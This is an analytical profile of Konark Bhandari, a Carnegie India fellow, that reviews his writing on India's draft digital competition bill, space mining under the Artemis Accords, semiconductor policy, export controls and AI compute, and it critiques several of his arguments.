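# Konark Bhandari: from competition law to technology policy at Carnegie India

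## Legal training, earlier posts and the move to Carnegie India

Konark Bhandari is an Indian lawyer and a fellow in the Technology and Society Program at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. He has written on competition law, outer space, semiconductors and export controls, and more recently on artificial intelligence.

Carnegie India began work in 2016 as the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute based in Washington. Its three programmes are technology and society, political economy, and security studies. The technology and society programme's work includes data governance and privacy, semiconductors and defence technology, AI and biosafety, India's public digital systems, and technology partnerships with the United States and the European Union. Bhandari has worked on quite different subjects within the programme.

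Antitrust, or competition law, restrains cartels, abuse of market power and mergers that would weaken competition. Export controls are government rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises government on them.

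### Law practice and the competition regulator

Bhandari earned a combined arts and law degree (BA LLB) at Symbiosis Law School in Pune and a master's degree (LLM) in corporate and financial services law at the National University of Singapore. He spent several years in Singapore with the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in its South Asia practice and its telecom, media and technology team. He also worked at the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator. Before joining Carnegie India, he held a fellowship at the Centre for the Digital Future, where he worked on how different countries regulate technology platforms.

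The fullest account of Bhandari's career, Carnegie Europe's profile page *Konark Bhandari*, gives no dates for his degrees or jobs, so the order of the Singapore and CCI posts is unclear. His earliest article for Carnegie appears to date from October 2021, and Carnegie's website still listed him as a fellow in November 2026. A shorter profile from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is also titled *Konark Bhandari* and places him in a "Technology and Security Program", though Carnegie calls the programme Technology and Society. Both profiles mention that an industry report on semiconductors acknowledged his contributions.

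The CCI enforces the Competition Act of 2002. Most of its cases begin with a complaint, but it can also open cases itself. If the commissioners initially think there is a case to answer, they direct their investigative arm, the office of the director general, to gather evidence, and then they rule. The losing side can appeal to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal and then to the Supreme Court.

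Bhandari worked in the office of the commission's chairperson, where he gave briefings on live cases and wrote speeches. He also sat on the Internal Coordination Committee for the commission's Think Tank on Digital Markets. Carnegie Europe doesn't name the cases or anything the committee produced, so his part in any decision is unknown. The post gave him a regulator's view of antitrust, and his later articles on the subject are mostly about how the regulator uses its powers.

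### Writing on digital competition

In December 2022 an Indian parliamentary committee recommended a new competition law for digital markets. In 2023 the government set up a Committee on Digital Competition Law, which published a report with a draft Digital Competition Bill early in 2024. The bill would set rules in advance (*ex ante*) for a class of very large firms, whereas ordinary competition law deals with conduct case by case after it has happened (*ex post*). It would bar firms that the CCI designated as "systemically significant digital enterprises" from nine practices, such as favouring their own products in search results or tying one product to another. The European Union already had a similar law, the Digital Markets Act.

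In *Assessing the “New” Approach to Antitrust Law*, Bhandari (2024) announced a series of articles on the proposal. One would examine why India needed such a law, and two more would examine whether the nine practices are inherently harmful. He also noted that digital markets have strong network effects (a service becomes more valuable as more people use it) and so tend to "tip" towards a few players. He has never disputed that part of the case for regulation.

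Ten months later, Bhandari (2025), in *Assessing the Need for a New Draft Digital Competition Bill*, drew on more than two dozen interviews and ten years of CCI orders to ask what gap the bill would fill. He looked first at detection. The CCI can open cases on its own motion, but such cases made up a single-digit percentage of its decisions in every year from 2014 to 2024. All but three concerned cartels, and only two of those three concerned digital markets. He inferred that the law already allowed the commission to detect problems in digital markets, but that it had chosen to pursue collusion in older industries such as paper, railways, oil and gas, and could turn the same attention to digital firms.

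His second line of evidence concerns speed. Section 33 of the Competition Act allows the CCI to halt conduct while a case is still running, which matters when a market may tip toward one firm before the final order. Complainants asked for such an order once in 2014–15 and eighteen times in 2021–22. The CCI granted three of the eighteen requests. Bhandari traced the CCI's caution to a 2010 Supreme Court ruling in a case involving the Steel Authority of India. The ruling requires the CCI to be satisfied, to a much higher standard than for opening an investigation, that a breach has occurred or is about to occur. The CCI must also find that a restraining order is necessary, and that there is either likely irreparable damage to a party or a definite threat to competition in the market.

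He thinks digital cases can meet this test, because nobody can restore a market once it has tipped. That seems right, but one of his explanations for the commission's reluctance is weaker. He writes that Indian law requires proof of harm to the whole market, which is harder to show than harm to one firm, but according to his own summary of the ruling, either kind of harm is enough.

The article is strongest on delays in appeals. Of three digital cases in which the CCI had reached a final order, one against Google had been before the appellate tribunal for six years, a second against Google had been at the Supreme Court for two years, and one against the travel company MakeMyTrip had been at the tribunal for two years. The draft bill kept the same appeal route. In the European Union, the slow stage is the European Commission's own decision, which takes 4.7 years on average, while each of the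 two levels of appeal takes about a year and a half or less. Because an *ex ante* law speeds up the regulator's stage, it would save a good deal of time in Europe but less in India, where the main delay is in the courts.

This counts against the bill as drafted, but it hardly vindicates the existing Act, under which the six-year appeal took place. Bhandari reported that 69 of the CCI's 195 posts were vacant in 2022–23, and left open whether that explained the small number of own-motion cases. PRS Legislative Research's later *Standing Committee Report Summary* put vacancies at 42 per cent, though the commission had by then set up a Digital Markets Division. A regulator this short of staff may not be able to do much more with its existing powers, but it would also struggle to run a new regime, so the shortage does not clearly favour either side.

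The article also challenges the claim that digital markets are becoming more concentrated. Antitrust agencies commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. Four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent give 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600, and on the scale Bhandari uses, a market above 2,000 is highly concentrated. The committee behind the bill did not calculate the index for any Indian digital market. Neither did the CCI in its 2020 study of e-commerce, where it inferred concentration from network effects. Bhandari is right that this is a poor substitute for measurement. He also concedes that the companies themselves hold much of the data and have done little to settle the question, so nobody has shown that concentration is low either.

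The government had withdrawn the draft bill by August 2025, but Bhandari (2025) still examined all nine practices in *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*. He argues that most of them call for the rule of reason, under which a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits in the particular case instead of condemning it outright.

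His most detailed example is bundling. A large firm sells products A and B at 100 rupees each, or both for 150. A smaller rival sells only B. Following an American case, *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth*, he assigns the entire 50-rupee discount to B, which gives B an effective price of 50. The bundle is probably lawful if the rival can match that price because it makes B for 40, but may be anticompetitive if the rival's cost is 60. He objects that the draft bill would make a designated firm's bundle unlawful without any such inquiry.

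The example misapplies the American test, which compares the effective price with the seller's own cost, as Bhandari's summary of the rule a few lines earlier suggests. He compares it with the rival's cost, which can reverse the result. If the large firm makes B for 45 and the rival makes it for 60, the bundle fails his version of the test but passes the court's because the large firm is more efficient. The correct test would suit his argument better, since he wants the law to protect competition, not less efficient competitors.

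He is less convincing on app stores. Google and Apple have charged developers commissions of up to 30 per cent, and he points out that ride-hailing platforms in India also take an average of 30 per cent, with travel at 22.5, food delivery at 16.5 and e-commerce at 14.1. The comparison shows that the committee singled out one sector, but not that 30 per cent is a competitive rate, because ride-hailing may lack competition too.

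His main legal complaint is that the draft left out two defences. One is legitimate business justification, which lets a firm explain the commercial reason for a practice and the regulator ask whether the practice was proportionate to it. The CCI already does this in ordinary cases, including one on Google's Play Store. The other would let a firm show that no less restrictive arrangement could have achieved the same end. Bhandari is open to some *ex ante* regulation. He finds the reasoning behind a ban on self-preferencing hard to dispute, and he would stop large firms from making a service conditional on consent to share data across all their other services. He thinks a future law should have these defences, clearer thresholds and fewer presumptions of harm.

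Carnegie disclosed with all three pieces that Google India and Amazon Seller Services had partly funded the research, and said the views were the author's alone. Two of the three cases he uses to show delay on appeal are against Google, and much of the material on the nine practices draws on Google's Play Store. His counts of CCI cases come from public orders, which readers can check. His view that the burden of proof should stay with those who want a new law is a judgement, and readers may reasonably keep the funding in mind when they weigh it.

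The debate has continued without the bill. *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India* (2026), published in The India Forum in May, takes the opposite view and calls for the draft to be revived, arguing that a few large companies dominate the AI supply chain and that the CCI's methods for studying it are out of date.

### Outer space and the meaning of "appropriation"

Bhandari's first Carnegie article, *India, the Quad, and the Future of Outer Space* (2021), examined a joint statement with a lawyer's attention to its wording. The leaders of the Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, had issued the statement on 24 September 2021, and it was their first to mention cooperation in outer space.

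Bhandari began with the Quad leaders' promise to consult on rules for the "sustainable use of outer space". The phrase most obviously refers to orbital debris, the dead satellites and fragments that threaten working spacecraft. India had added to this debris with an anti-satellite test in 2019. But Bhandari noticed that a United Nations report of July 2021 had listed norms on the exploitation of resources among its examples of responsible behaviour in space. If "sustainable use" had that wider sense, the Quad had opened discussion of space mining. The wording of a UN report is weak evidence of what the four leaders meant, and he offered this reading only as a possibility.

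Mining in space raises a legal problem that dates back to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty was written during the Cold War, when each superpower feared that the other would claim the moon. Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, but Article I allows all states to explore and use them freely. The drafters did not say whether a company that digs up lunar ice and sells it has used the moon or appropriated part of it.

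In October 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for civil space exploration linked to the American programme to return people to the moon. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Twelve countries had signed when Bhandari wrote, including every member of the Quad except India. He acknowledged that some lawyers distrusted the clause, but argued that the United States has an incentive to keep its companies from violating the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation, because Article VI of the treaty makes states responsible for what their nationals do in space.

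Article VI makes states responsible for private as well as government activities, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise private operators. But the dispute over mining is about what counts as a breach, which Article VI does not settle. If an American company extracted ice from a lunar crater, the United States would be responsible for a breach of Article II only if extraction counted as appropriation. The incentive Bhandari describes therefore depends on the meaning of Article II first being settled by other means, and the American government has already interpreted it in its own favour.

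Article VI is still useful in this debate, though for a different purpose. It treats private ventures as national activities for which a state is responsible, which makes it difficult for a company to argue that Article II forbids only *national* appropriation and so does not apply to private firms. This helps those who want the ban to cover private miners, but it does not show that mining is permitted.

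The main disagreement is over Articles I and II. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy (2023) explain in *The Artemis Accords* that the United States reads Article I as allowing the removal of resources and Article II as not limiting ownership of resources once they are removed. A 2015 American statute gives citizens the right to own and sell such material. Critics answer that "use" need not include commercial exploitation. Some also cite the 1979 Moon Agreement, which requires states first to create an international regime to share the benefits, but only eighteen states had joined it by March 2023, none of them a spacefaring power. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy conclude that the treaty's wording allows different readings. They add that the Accords are a political commitment and are not legally binding.

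They also raise a problem that Bhandari's article leaves out. Signatories may declare "safety zones" of no fixed size around their operations, and these can last as long as the work does. A long-lived zone around a mine could come close to appropriation by use, regardless of one's view on ownership of the ice.

Bhandari was more careful with the phrase "common heritage of mankind", which India had used in a submission to the UN and which many people take to rule out private gain from space. He understood the phrase as a ban on appropriation in the Moon Agreement, which India had signed but never ratified. But the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses it alongside rules that permit seabed mining. This comparison supports his conclusion that India's use of the phrase did not commit it against mining, and that India could join the Accords without contradicting itself.

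Bhandari argued that if each country wrote its own rules, companies would shop for the loosest ones, leading to crowded orbits and more debris. He therefore recommended that India help shape a common framework, with the Artemis Accords as a good starting point, but first write a national space policy that gave private firms a role. He said every American administration since Eisenhower's had issued such a policy. *India and the Artemis Accords*, an issue paper from Takshashila, another Indian think tank, was warier. It concluded that the Accords mostly fit existing space law and could help India's lunar plans, but would allow unregulated mining.

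India has since done both. The cabinet's security committee approved a space policy on 6 April 2023, and the government published it two weeks later, as ThePrint's *Indian Space Policy* (2023) reported. India signed the Accords in Washington on 21 June 2023, the twenty-seventh country to sign, according to NASA (2023). There is no evidence that Bhandari's article influenced either decision. Mohanty, in *Interpreting India’s onboarding to the Artemis club*, recalls that the signing surprised India's space community because the government had consulted few people outside government, if any.

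The policy went further than he had asked. A clause quoted in The Space Review allows private companies to own, use and sell resources they recover from an asteroid or elsewhere in space, subject to applicable law and India's international obligations. Those obligations include Article II, so the clause does not remove the ambiguity. The number of governments that accept the American reading may matter more, since lawyers consider how states behave when interpreting a treaty. NASA (2026) counted sixty-eight signatories by June 2026.

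## Writing on semiconductors and export controls

In 2023 Bhandari turned to semiconductors, the chips used in products from cars to AI systems. Engineers design a chip's circuit, and a factory called a fab prints many copies of it on a silicon disc called a wafer. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer, encases the chips and tests them. India had many chip designers but hardly any factories, and its only fab, a government laboratory at Mohali, mainly served the space programme. In December 2021 the government set up the India Semiconductor Mission (ISM), with a budget of ₹76,000 crore (about $9 billion), to screen chip projects and subsidise the ones it approves.

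### Whether India was ready to make chips

In *Is India “Ready” for Semiconductor Manufacturing?* (2023), Bhandari asked why investors should take India seriously when its chip policies of 2007 and 2013 had failed. The title refers to an American factsheet of January 2023, which listed specific joint projects in space and defence but only an industry "readiness assessment" for chips. Bhandari thought some Indians might find the phrase disparaging, but he accepted the premise and wrote that India had almost no capacity for large-scale chip manufacturing.

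He blamed the 2007 failure on slow rollout and small subsidies. The government had offered 20 per cent of a plant's capital cost inside special economic zones and 25 per cent outside them, when India's electronics market was worth only about $28 billion. Under the far better terms offered after 2021, the central government would pay half the cost of an approved fab and expected the state government to add another 20 per cent, according to the *India Semiconductor Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

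Bhandari doubted that money would be enough, and his main example was Chartered Semiconductor, a Singaporean state-backed chipmaker founded in 1987, the same year as Taiwan's TSMC. By some accounts, Chartered had the better technology in the 1990s, and its customers included Qualcomm and Broadcom. But Singapore lacked the many local design firms whose needs kept TSMC's processes up to date in Taiwan, and its state investment company sold Chartered in 2009. India, by contrast, has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, but most work for foreign companies that own the designs and have them made elsewhere. Chartered's example shows why a large design workforce would not by itself bring a new Indian fab any customers, though one failed company can't prove a general rule.

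He also worried about the ISM's independence. It sits inside a company chaired by the minister for electronics and IT, so it competes for attention with matters such as data protection. He suggested giving it its own budget and having it report to Parliament, or making it a body that spans several ministries, since a fab needs water, power, customs clearance and transport. The ISM stayed under the ministry but had still approved ten projects by August 2025.

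His point about trade was weaker. He feared that India's refusal to join the second Information Technology Agreement, an expansion of a 1997 tariff pact, would put off chip companies that deal only with members of the agreement. But India belongs to the original pact, and the American memory-chip maker Micron announced an Indian plant a month after the article appeared.

In the article, Bhandari was most prescient about land. Buying land for industry in India is slow and often ends in court. Under land pooling, owners hand their plots to a public authority, which lays out roads and services and then gives each owner a plot near the original one. The plots are worth more after the work, and the authority uses part of the increase to pay for it. Bhandari pointed to Dholera in Gujarat, an industrial region assembled this way, which some people already considered the best site for a fab. Nine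 months later, the cabinet approved Tata Electronics' plan to build a fab there.

### Export controls and the split with China

In his longer paper of June 2023, *The Geopolitics of the Semiconductor Industry and India's Place in It*, Bhandari asked whether the United States and China were heading for a lasting technological separation, and where that would leave India. He distinguished the current split, in which governments were deliberately separating supply chains, from what he called "fragmentation by default", the drift of chip manufacturing to East Asia from the 1980s. In that earlier shift, companies moved production to save money, and Washington had no strategy to stop them.

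The paper's best evidence is its history of the Trump administration's trade talks. At first the administration saw chips as something to sell, and it was interested when China offered to raise its purchases of American chips to $200 billion over six years. The chip companies refused. Trade statistics count a chip as an export to the country that packages it, often Malaysia or Mexico, so the promised sales would have appeared as exports to China only if the companies had moved packaging there. They did not want to pay for the move, and they feared that Beijing could cut off supplies in an emergency. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the telecoms company Huawei on a list that barred American firms from supplying it without a licence.

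Bhandari also linked the controls to the chip shortage of the early 2020s. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before the rules took effect, which left fewer for everyone else. He called the stockpiling the most significant cause of the shortage, ahead of the pandemic and a series of fires and droughts, but his account gives no estimate of how many chips it took off the market.

He predicted that Washington would keep the controls and reported that it was considering wider controls on older technology. His account has mostly proved accurate. In 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which could restrict sales of older chipmaking machines to China. But in May 2025 Washington announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had limited exports of advanced AI chips by country.

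In *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls*, published in November, Bhandari (2023) examined how the controls would affect India. He first distinguished them from tariffs. An American tariff on Chinese goods makes them more expensive, so a country such as Vietnam can win the business. An export control cuts off an input that may have no substitute, and third countries can lose as well. Japan and the Netherlands had tightened their rules alongside the United States but without naming China, so their exporters would probably need a licence for every destination, including India. China had meanwhile begun to require licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

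An export that needs a licence may still be approved, and the essay gives no figures on refusals. Bhandari's later work with Rudra Chaudhuri, a colleague at Carnegie India, reported that under 0.5 per cent of American exports to India needed a licence under the Commerce Department's rules, and that the department refused few applications. These figures do not cover Dutch or Japanese licences, which matter more for chipmaking machines.

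The essay also warned about diversion. Some people suspected that sanctioned Russian buyers were getting advanced chips through India, and a country that wants controlled technology has to convince the seller that the technology won't be passed on. Bhandari advised more care, but noted that Indian customs officers often cannot tell where goods are going.

### The initiative with Washington

The main channel for these questions was the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which the two governments announced in May 2022 and launched in January 2023 under their national security councils. Carnegie India was close to the initiative from the start. *The U.S.-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)* (Chaudhuri, Bhandari and Singh, 2023) reported on unofficial discussions that Carnegie India led with officials and companies from both countries.

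Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, then concluded that the initiative was working. They compared what had happened with the promises in a joint statement of June 2023 and several official factsheets, and drew on two years of interviews and meetings. They acknowledged that officials pad such statements, that some of the deals were older than iCET, and that they had taken part in the process they were judging.

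Chaudhuri and Bhandari's leading example was Micron's packaging plant in Gujarat. It would cost $2.75 billion, of which Micron would pay $825 million and the central and state governments the remaining 70 per cent. In under six months, Micron also got an advance pricing agreement, which settles how the tax authorities will treat dealings between its branches. Comparable agreements can take six years. They wrote that the investment was not a direct result of iCET, and that nobody could establish what would have happened without it. Their "yes" is therefore good evidence that the promised projects were progressing, but much weaker evidence that iCET was the reason.

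On export controls they described a more modest improvement. American officials had held workshops for Indian companies, and some entrepreneurs had received licences in three or four months instead of a year or more. They put the American refusal rate at about 1 per cent, but their figures of 500 to 800 refusals in more than 40,000 applications give a rate of up to 2 per cent. Indian officials told them that the paperwork was deterring some firms from applying, and neither rate counts firms that never apply. An American exemption that India received in 2018 was also little used. In 2022 it covered only about $7.7 million of trade with India, against $1.3 billion for other countries. They recommended a publicly funded legal service for small firms, and more Indian companies on the American list of pre-approved buyers, which then had one Indian entry and ten Chinese.

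Chaudhuri and Bhandari also closely examined a plan for an Indian fab that would supply the Indian and US armed forces, with the US Space Force as a partner. The Pentagon had tried something similar in the 2000s with its Trusted Foundry Program. Military orders never exceeded 2 per cent of any participating company's sales, accreditation was expensive, and big manufacturers such as Intel and TSMC did not join. They concluded that the Indian fab would need commercial customers too, and press reports suggested that its backers planned for them.

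They were annoyed that the State Department wanted a comprehensive assessment of India's chip industry before releasing money from a fund for international projects, because industry bodies had already done one, the "readiness assessment" mentioned in the January 2023 factsheet. The American and Indian chip industry associations had commissioned it from ITIF, whose researcher made two trips to India and interviewed dozens of people. ITIF's *Assessing India's Readiness to Assume a Greater Role* (2024) estimated that a chipmaker may weigh as many as 500 factors when choosing a site, and put stable, predictable policy ahead of subsidies. ITIF's *India Could Add Five or More Semiconductor Facilities in Five Years* (2024) stated the main finding in its title, on condition that India made the right policy choices.

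Because the industry had paid for the first study, a government might reasonably want its own before spending public money. Bhandari seems to have had a small part in that first study. The final report quotes his May 2023 article on how manufacturing spreads know-how to local firms and cites it in an endnote, but his name does not appear in the acknowledgements. This may be the industry report that his professional profiles mention.

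Chaudhuri and Bhandari also expected India to attract eight to ten packaging plants by 2026, with up to 60,000 direct jobs. By May 2026 the ISM had approved eight packaging projects and two fabs, according to Borecraft's blog post *India’s chip fabs are arriving without a supply chain to feed them* (2026), so the estimate of plants was about right. The jobs estimate looks high. Reaching 60,000 would take an average of at least 6,000 direct jobs per plant, and the two governments expected Micron's plant, a large one, to create up to 5,000.

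iCET itself did not last. The paper had advised against over-institutionalising it, as ThePrint's *Carnegie India report on iCET highlights successes & strategic path forward* (2024) noted, and in February 2025 the new American administration and India announced a successor called TRUST. Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues reviewed it in a 2025 collection for which Bhandari wrote the chapter on chip supply chains.

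### Ten approvals and a case for used machines

*India's Semiconductor Mission*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August 2025, reviews the India Semiconductor Mission (ISM) after nearly four years. By then the ISM had approved ten projects, from Tata's $10 billion fab to the expansion of an existing plant in Mohali. The review contrasts China's effort to replace foreign technology with India's approach of paying a large foreign company to come in the hope that its suppliers will follow, much as India had done with Apple.

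The review is most interesting on why so many projects went to Gujarat, Prime Minister Narendra Modi's home state. It credits Gujarat's early chip policy, the size of Dholera, quick execution and the pull of Micron's plant, rather than the political pressure that many people suspect. It also shows that subsidies can't be the whole explanation. Gujarat tops up the central subsidy by 40 per cent, while Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and two other states offer 50 per cent. Uttar Pradesh has an even more generous scheme but has attracted no major chip company. This comparison doesn't rule out political pressure, which could also explain why companies passed up better offers.

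The verdict that things were going "without major hiccups" is generous. According to the same review, a consortium signed a memorandum of understanding with Karnataka in 2022 for a $3 billion investment that never arrived, and foreign companies still own most of what Indian engineers design. An approval is also only a decision to subsidise a plant. In May 2026 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, reported in *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* that imports met 90 to 95 per cent of India's chip demand.

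In October 2025, Bhandari considered whether India should be more willing to buy used chipmaking machines. Mittal and Bhandari (2025), in *Revisiting the Usage of Refurbished Equipment in India’s Semiconductor Ecosystem*, examined the planned upgrade of the Mohali laboratory. The government had set aside ₹10,000 crore (about $1.2 billion) to raise the laboratory's output from 500–600 to 1,500 wafers a month and to add chips made with gallium nitride, a material suited to high-power electronics.

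Indian trade rules allow imports of refurbished machines with about 80 per cent of their working life left. Some companies believed that a May 2024 circular had banned these imports, but Mittal and Bhandari found that it covered only consumer goods. The Mohali tender was stricter than the trade rules. It accepted refurbished tools only from the original manufacturer, with ten years of support, and required the supporting utilities to be new. Mittal and Bhandari argued that used machines arrive sooner and cost less, and that the laboratory could use them to train the engineers India lacks.

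Their reading of the rules is convincing, but their economic case is incomplete because they give no prices or delivery times for new and used tools. The laboratory already spends ₹127 crore a year on repairs and maintenance, which officials blame on refurbishing old equipment, and as a supplier of chips for rockets and defence it has good reason to pay for reliability. The tender and the general rules also share the 80 per cent threshold, so they differ less than the article implies. The training argument is stronger, because a breakdown on a practice line does not delay a launch.

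Two months later Bhandari spoke to the news agency ANI, and The Tribune carried his remarks in *India accelerating semiconductor ambitions, entering decisive new phase* (2025). He said that Chinese restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets had made supplies uncertain for chipmakers, and that India had responded with a critical minerals mission and a ₹7,280 crore subsidy for making magnets. Only the minerals mission could help with gallium and germanium. He also said that the ISM had allocated its whole first budget and that he expected a second phase, ISM 2.0, to subsidise suppliers of gases, chemicals and materials. The government announced ISM 2.0 in its 2026 budget, though Bhandari still called it "upcoming" in June.

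### ASML, Tata and the Dholera fab

In *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem Is Maturing*, Bhandari (2026) took a memorandum of understanding between Tata Electronics and the Dutch company ASML as a sign that India's chip industry had reached "critical mass". The two companies signed it on 16 May 2026. ASML's lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on wafers, are for the fab Tata is building in Dholera. The fab has a planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month and will use technology licensed from Taiwan's Powerchip (PSMC).

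His first argument is that ASML needs customers outside China. Export controls have restricted its sales there since 2023, and the MATCH Act could extend the limits to more of its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older of its two main types. Chipmaking tools last for decades, so a supplier that arrives after a fab has chosen its equipment may wait a long time for another chance. This gives ASML a good reason to court Tata early, but it is weak evidence that ASML depends on India, and Bhandari himself reports that the company raised its 2026 sales forecast despite the threat of new controls. He also suggests that India could help ASML reach a target of 600 DUV installations by 2025–26, but that period was nearly over and Dholera was still under construction.

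Second, he argues that India does not need ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost far more. The physics supports him. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly *k* × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the printing process. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and put water under the lens to raise NA to 1.35. With *k* at 0.28, the smallest feature they can print is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nanometres. This is small enough for the generation of chips called "28-nanometre", whose narrowest wires are, despite the name, around 45 nanometres wide.

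Bhandari goes further and says EUV is not essential to making better chips, citing Micron, which improved its memory chips using only DUV. One memory maker's experience doesn't show that the same is true of the most advanced processors, but there are no plans to make those at Dholera.

The third step concerns trust. The Dutch government will want to know that machines sent to India will not be diverted elsewhere, a worry Bhandari raised in 2023. In September 2025 India revised SCOMET, its export-control list, to add lithography tools that can resolve features of 45 nanometres or less. The revision went beyond the list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate such controls. Bhandari reads this as groundwork for deals like ASML's. The revision's effect depends on the value of *k* that the rule prescribes, which he does not mention. If *k* is 0.28, the machine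 described above has a calculated resolution of 40 nanometres and needs a licence to leave India, but if *k* is 0.35, the resolution is 50 nanometres and the rule does not apply.

Finally, he returns to used equipment and asks whether ISM 2.0 could encourage its use. ASML sold 27 refurbished lithography systems in 2025 and has sold more than 600 in all. Of those it sold over the past thirty years, 95 per cent were still active at the end of 2025. That record answers some of the doubts about reliability at Mohali. But Indian fabs would have to compete for a worldwide supply of only 27 machines a year, so his description of refurbished tools as a potentially "huge play" for ASML in India seems too strong.

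The larger weakness is the argument's reliance on MoUs, which are not orders. Bhandari concedes that each of Tata's recent MoUs, including those with Intel and Tokyo Electron, may not mean much by itself, but argues that together they show an industry taking shape. They show that suppliers are interested, but not that anyone has bought a machine. Karnataka's lost $3 billion project also began with an MoU.

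News about the fab soon made his optimism harder to justify. Bhandari had written on 2 June that Dholera would make 28-nanometre chips. On 20 July, TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the fab would start mainly with 90-nanometre technology and that commercial production had been delayed to mid-2028. The older process suits cheaper industrial and car chips and could become obsolete in the coming years, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Tata Electronics to launch India’s first chip fab on 90-nanometre technology* (2026).

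Tata replied that it had always planned to begin with mature technology and move to 28 nanometres later, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to Start India’s First Chip Fab with 90nm Technology*. The Powerchip licence does cover processes from 28 to 110 nanometres. But Inc42's *Tata’s Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India’s First Chip By 2026*, which put the first chip at the end of 2026, cited an interview in which Powerchip's chairman had said that the fab would open with 28-nanometre chips. The public timetable has moved by about a year and a half.

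Bhandari's technical point still holds despite the slower start, since 90-nanometre chips are easier to print than 28-nanometre ones. But his commercial point is weaker, because ASML has less reason to hurry, and less to sell at first, if the fab starts later and with simpler chips.

Packaging is further along. In May 2026 Borecraft listed two plants in commercial production, one owned by Micron and the other by the Indian company Kaynes, both at Sanand in Gujarat. Neither makes wafers. To make them, Tata needs people who have run a fab. Bhandari had argued in *Taiwan-India Chips Cooperation and the Logic of Choosing India* (2024) that Taiwan's expertise was especially valuable to India. By early 2026 Tata had sent a couple of hundred employees to train at Powerchip, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*, and one person familiar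 with the programme still called talent "the biggest gap".

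## Writing on AI: access to chips and models, and safety institutes

Bhandari's work on export controls dealt with machines and materials that a foreign government could withhold from India. In 2026 he extended this concern to artificial intelligence in an essay, a book chapter and a longer article.

### Pax Silica and the AI Diffusion Rule

Pax Silica is a declaration on AI and semiconductor supply chains that the United States and several partners signed in December 2025. India was not among them. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would get an invitation, and India signed in February 2026, on the last day of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

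In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) argued that the declaration was always more about AI than chips, although many Indian commentators took it for a chip agreement. He counted seven uses of "artificial intelligence" in the text and one of "semiconductors", and thought the focus on AI explained why India signed at an AI summit. A word count is a crude test, since much of any AI supply chain consists of chips and the machines that make them. His better evidence is the declaration's stated aim of giving "trusted partners" access to the full range of technology behind the AI economy.

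That aim matters to India because of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule exempted eighteen countries from its limits on advanced AI chips. India was in the second tier, where buyers needed licences and faced caps on total purchases. They could exceed certain thresholds only if their government gave assurances to Washington. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Bhandari calls Pax Silica a further "volte-face", because it offers access and so far attaches no licensing requirement.

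Bhandari is right about the change of attitude, but Pax Silica is a statement of aims that a later administration could ignore, whereas the Diffusion Rule was a regulation. He seems aware of this, as he wrote that the details were still missing and that Washington should at least assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted.

He also expected India to hedge. He thought that if it shut Chinese suppliers out of its AI supply chain, it would do so for its own reasons, as it had with Huawei's telecoms equipment. India's weak point was hardware, because the cheap compute the government offers Indian developers runs on Nvidia and Google processors. He saw an opening because American controls had left Chinese firms short of chips and busy with demand at home. Indian companies already rank among the top ten global suppliers of some data-centre equipment,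 such as backup power systems and switchgear.

### The IndiaAI Mission and bought compute

In July, Bhandari (2026) turned to India's own policy in *Build, Not Buy*. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion), about 44 per cent of it for compute. The mission set out to assemble 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, and had about 38,000 by late 2025. The government now wants 100,000 by the end of 2026, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Carnegie India's collection of essays on the summit.

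Bhandari calls this genuine progress but doubts that acquiring GPUs amounts to building an AI future. He reviewed five government papers on AI from January 2025 to March 2026 and found that most mention compute only as something to procure. He writes that the ISM hired a small team of industry experts, published little about its plans and delivered results.

The comparison is tilted in the ISM's favor because the ISM started more than two years earlier with a budget seven times as large. The ISM was set up to attract factories, while the IndiaAI Mission covers access to compute, data, models, skills and startups, but not chipmaking. The ISM has also done a good deal of buying. For example, public money covers most of the cost of Micron's plant, which Micron owns.

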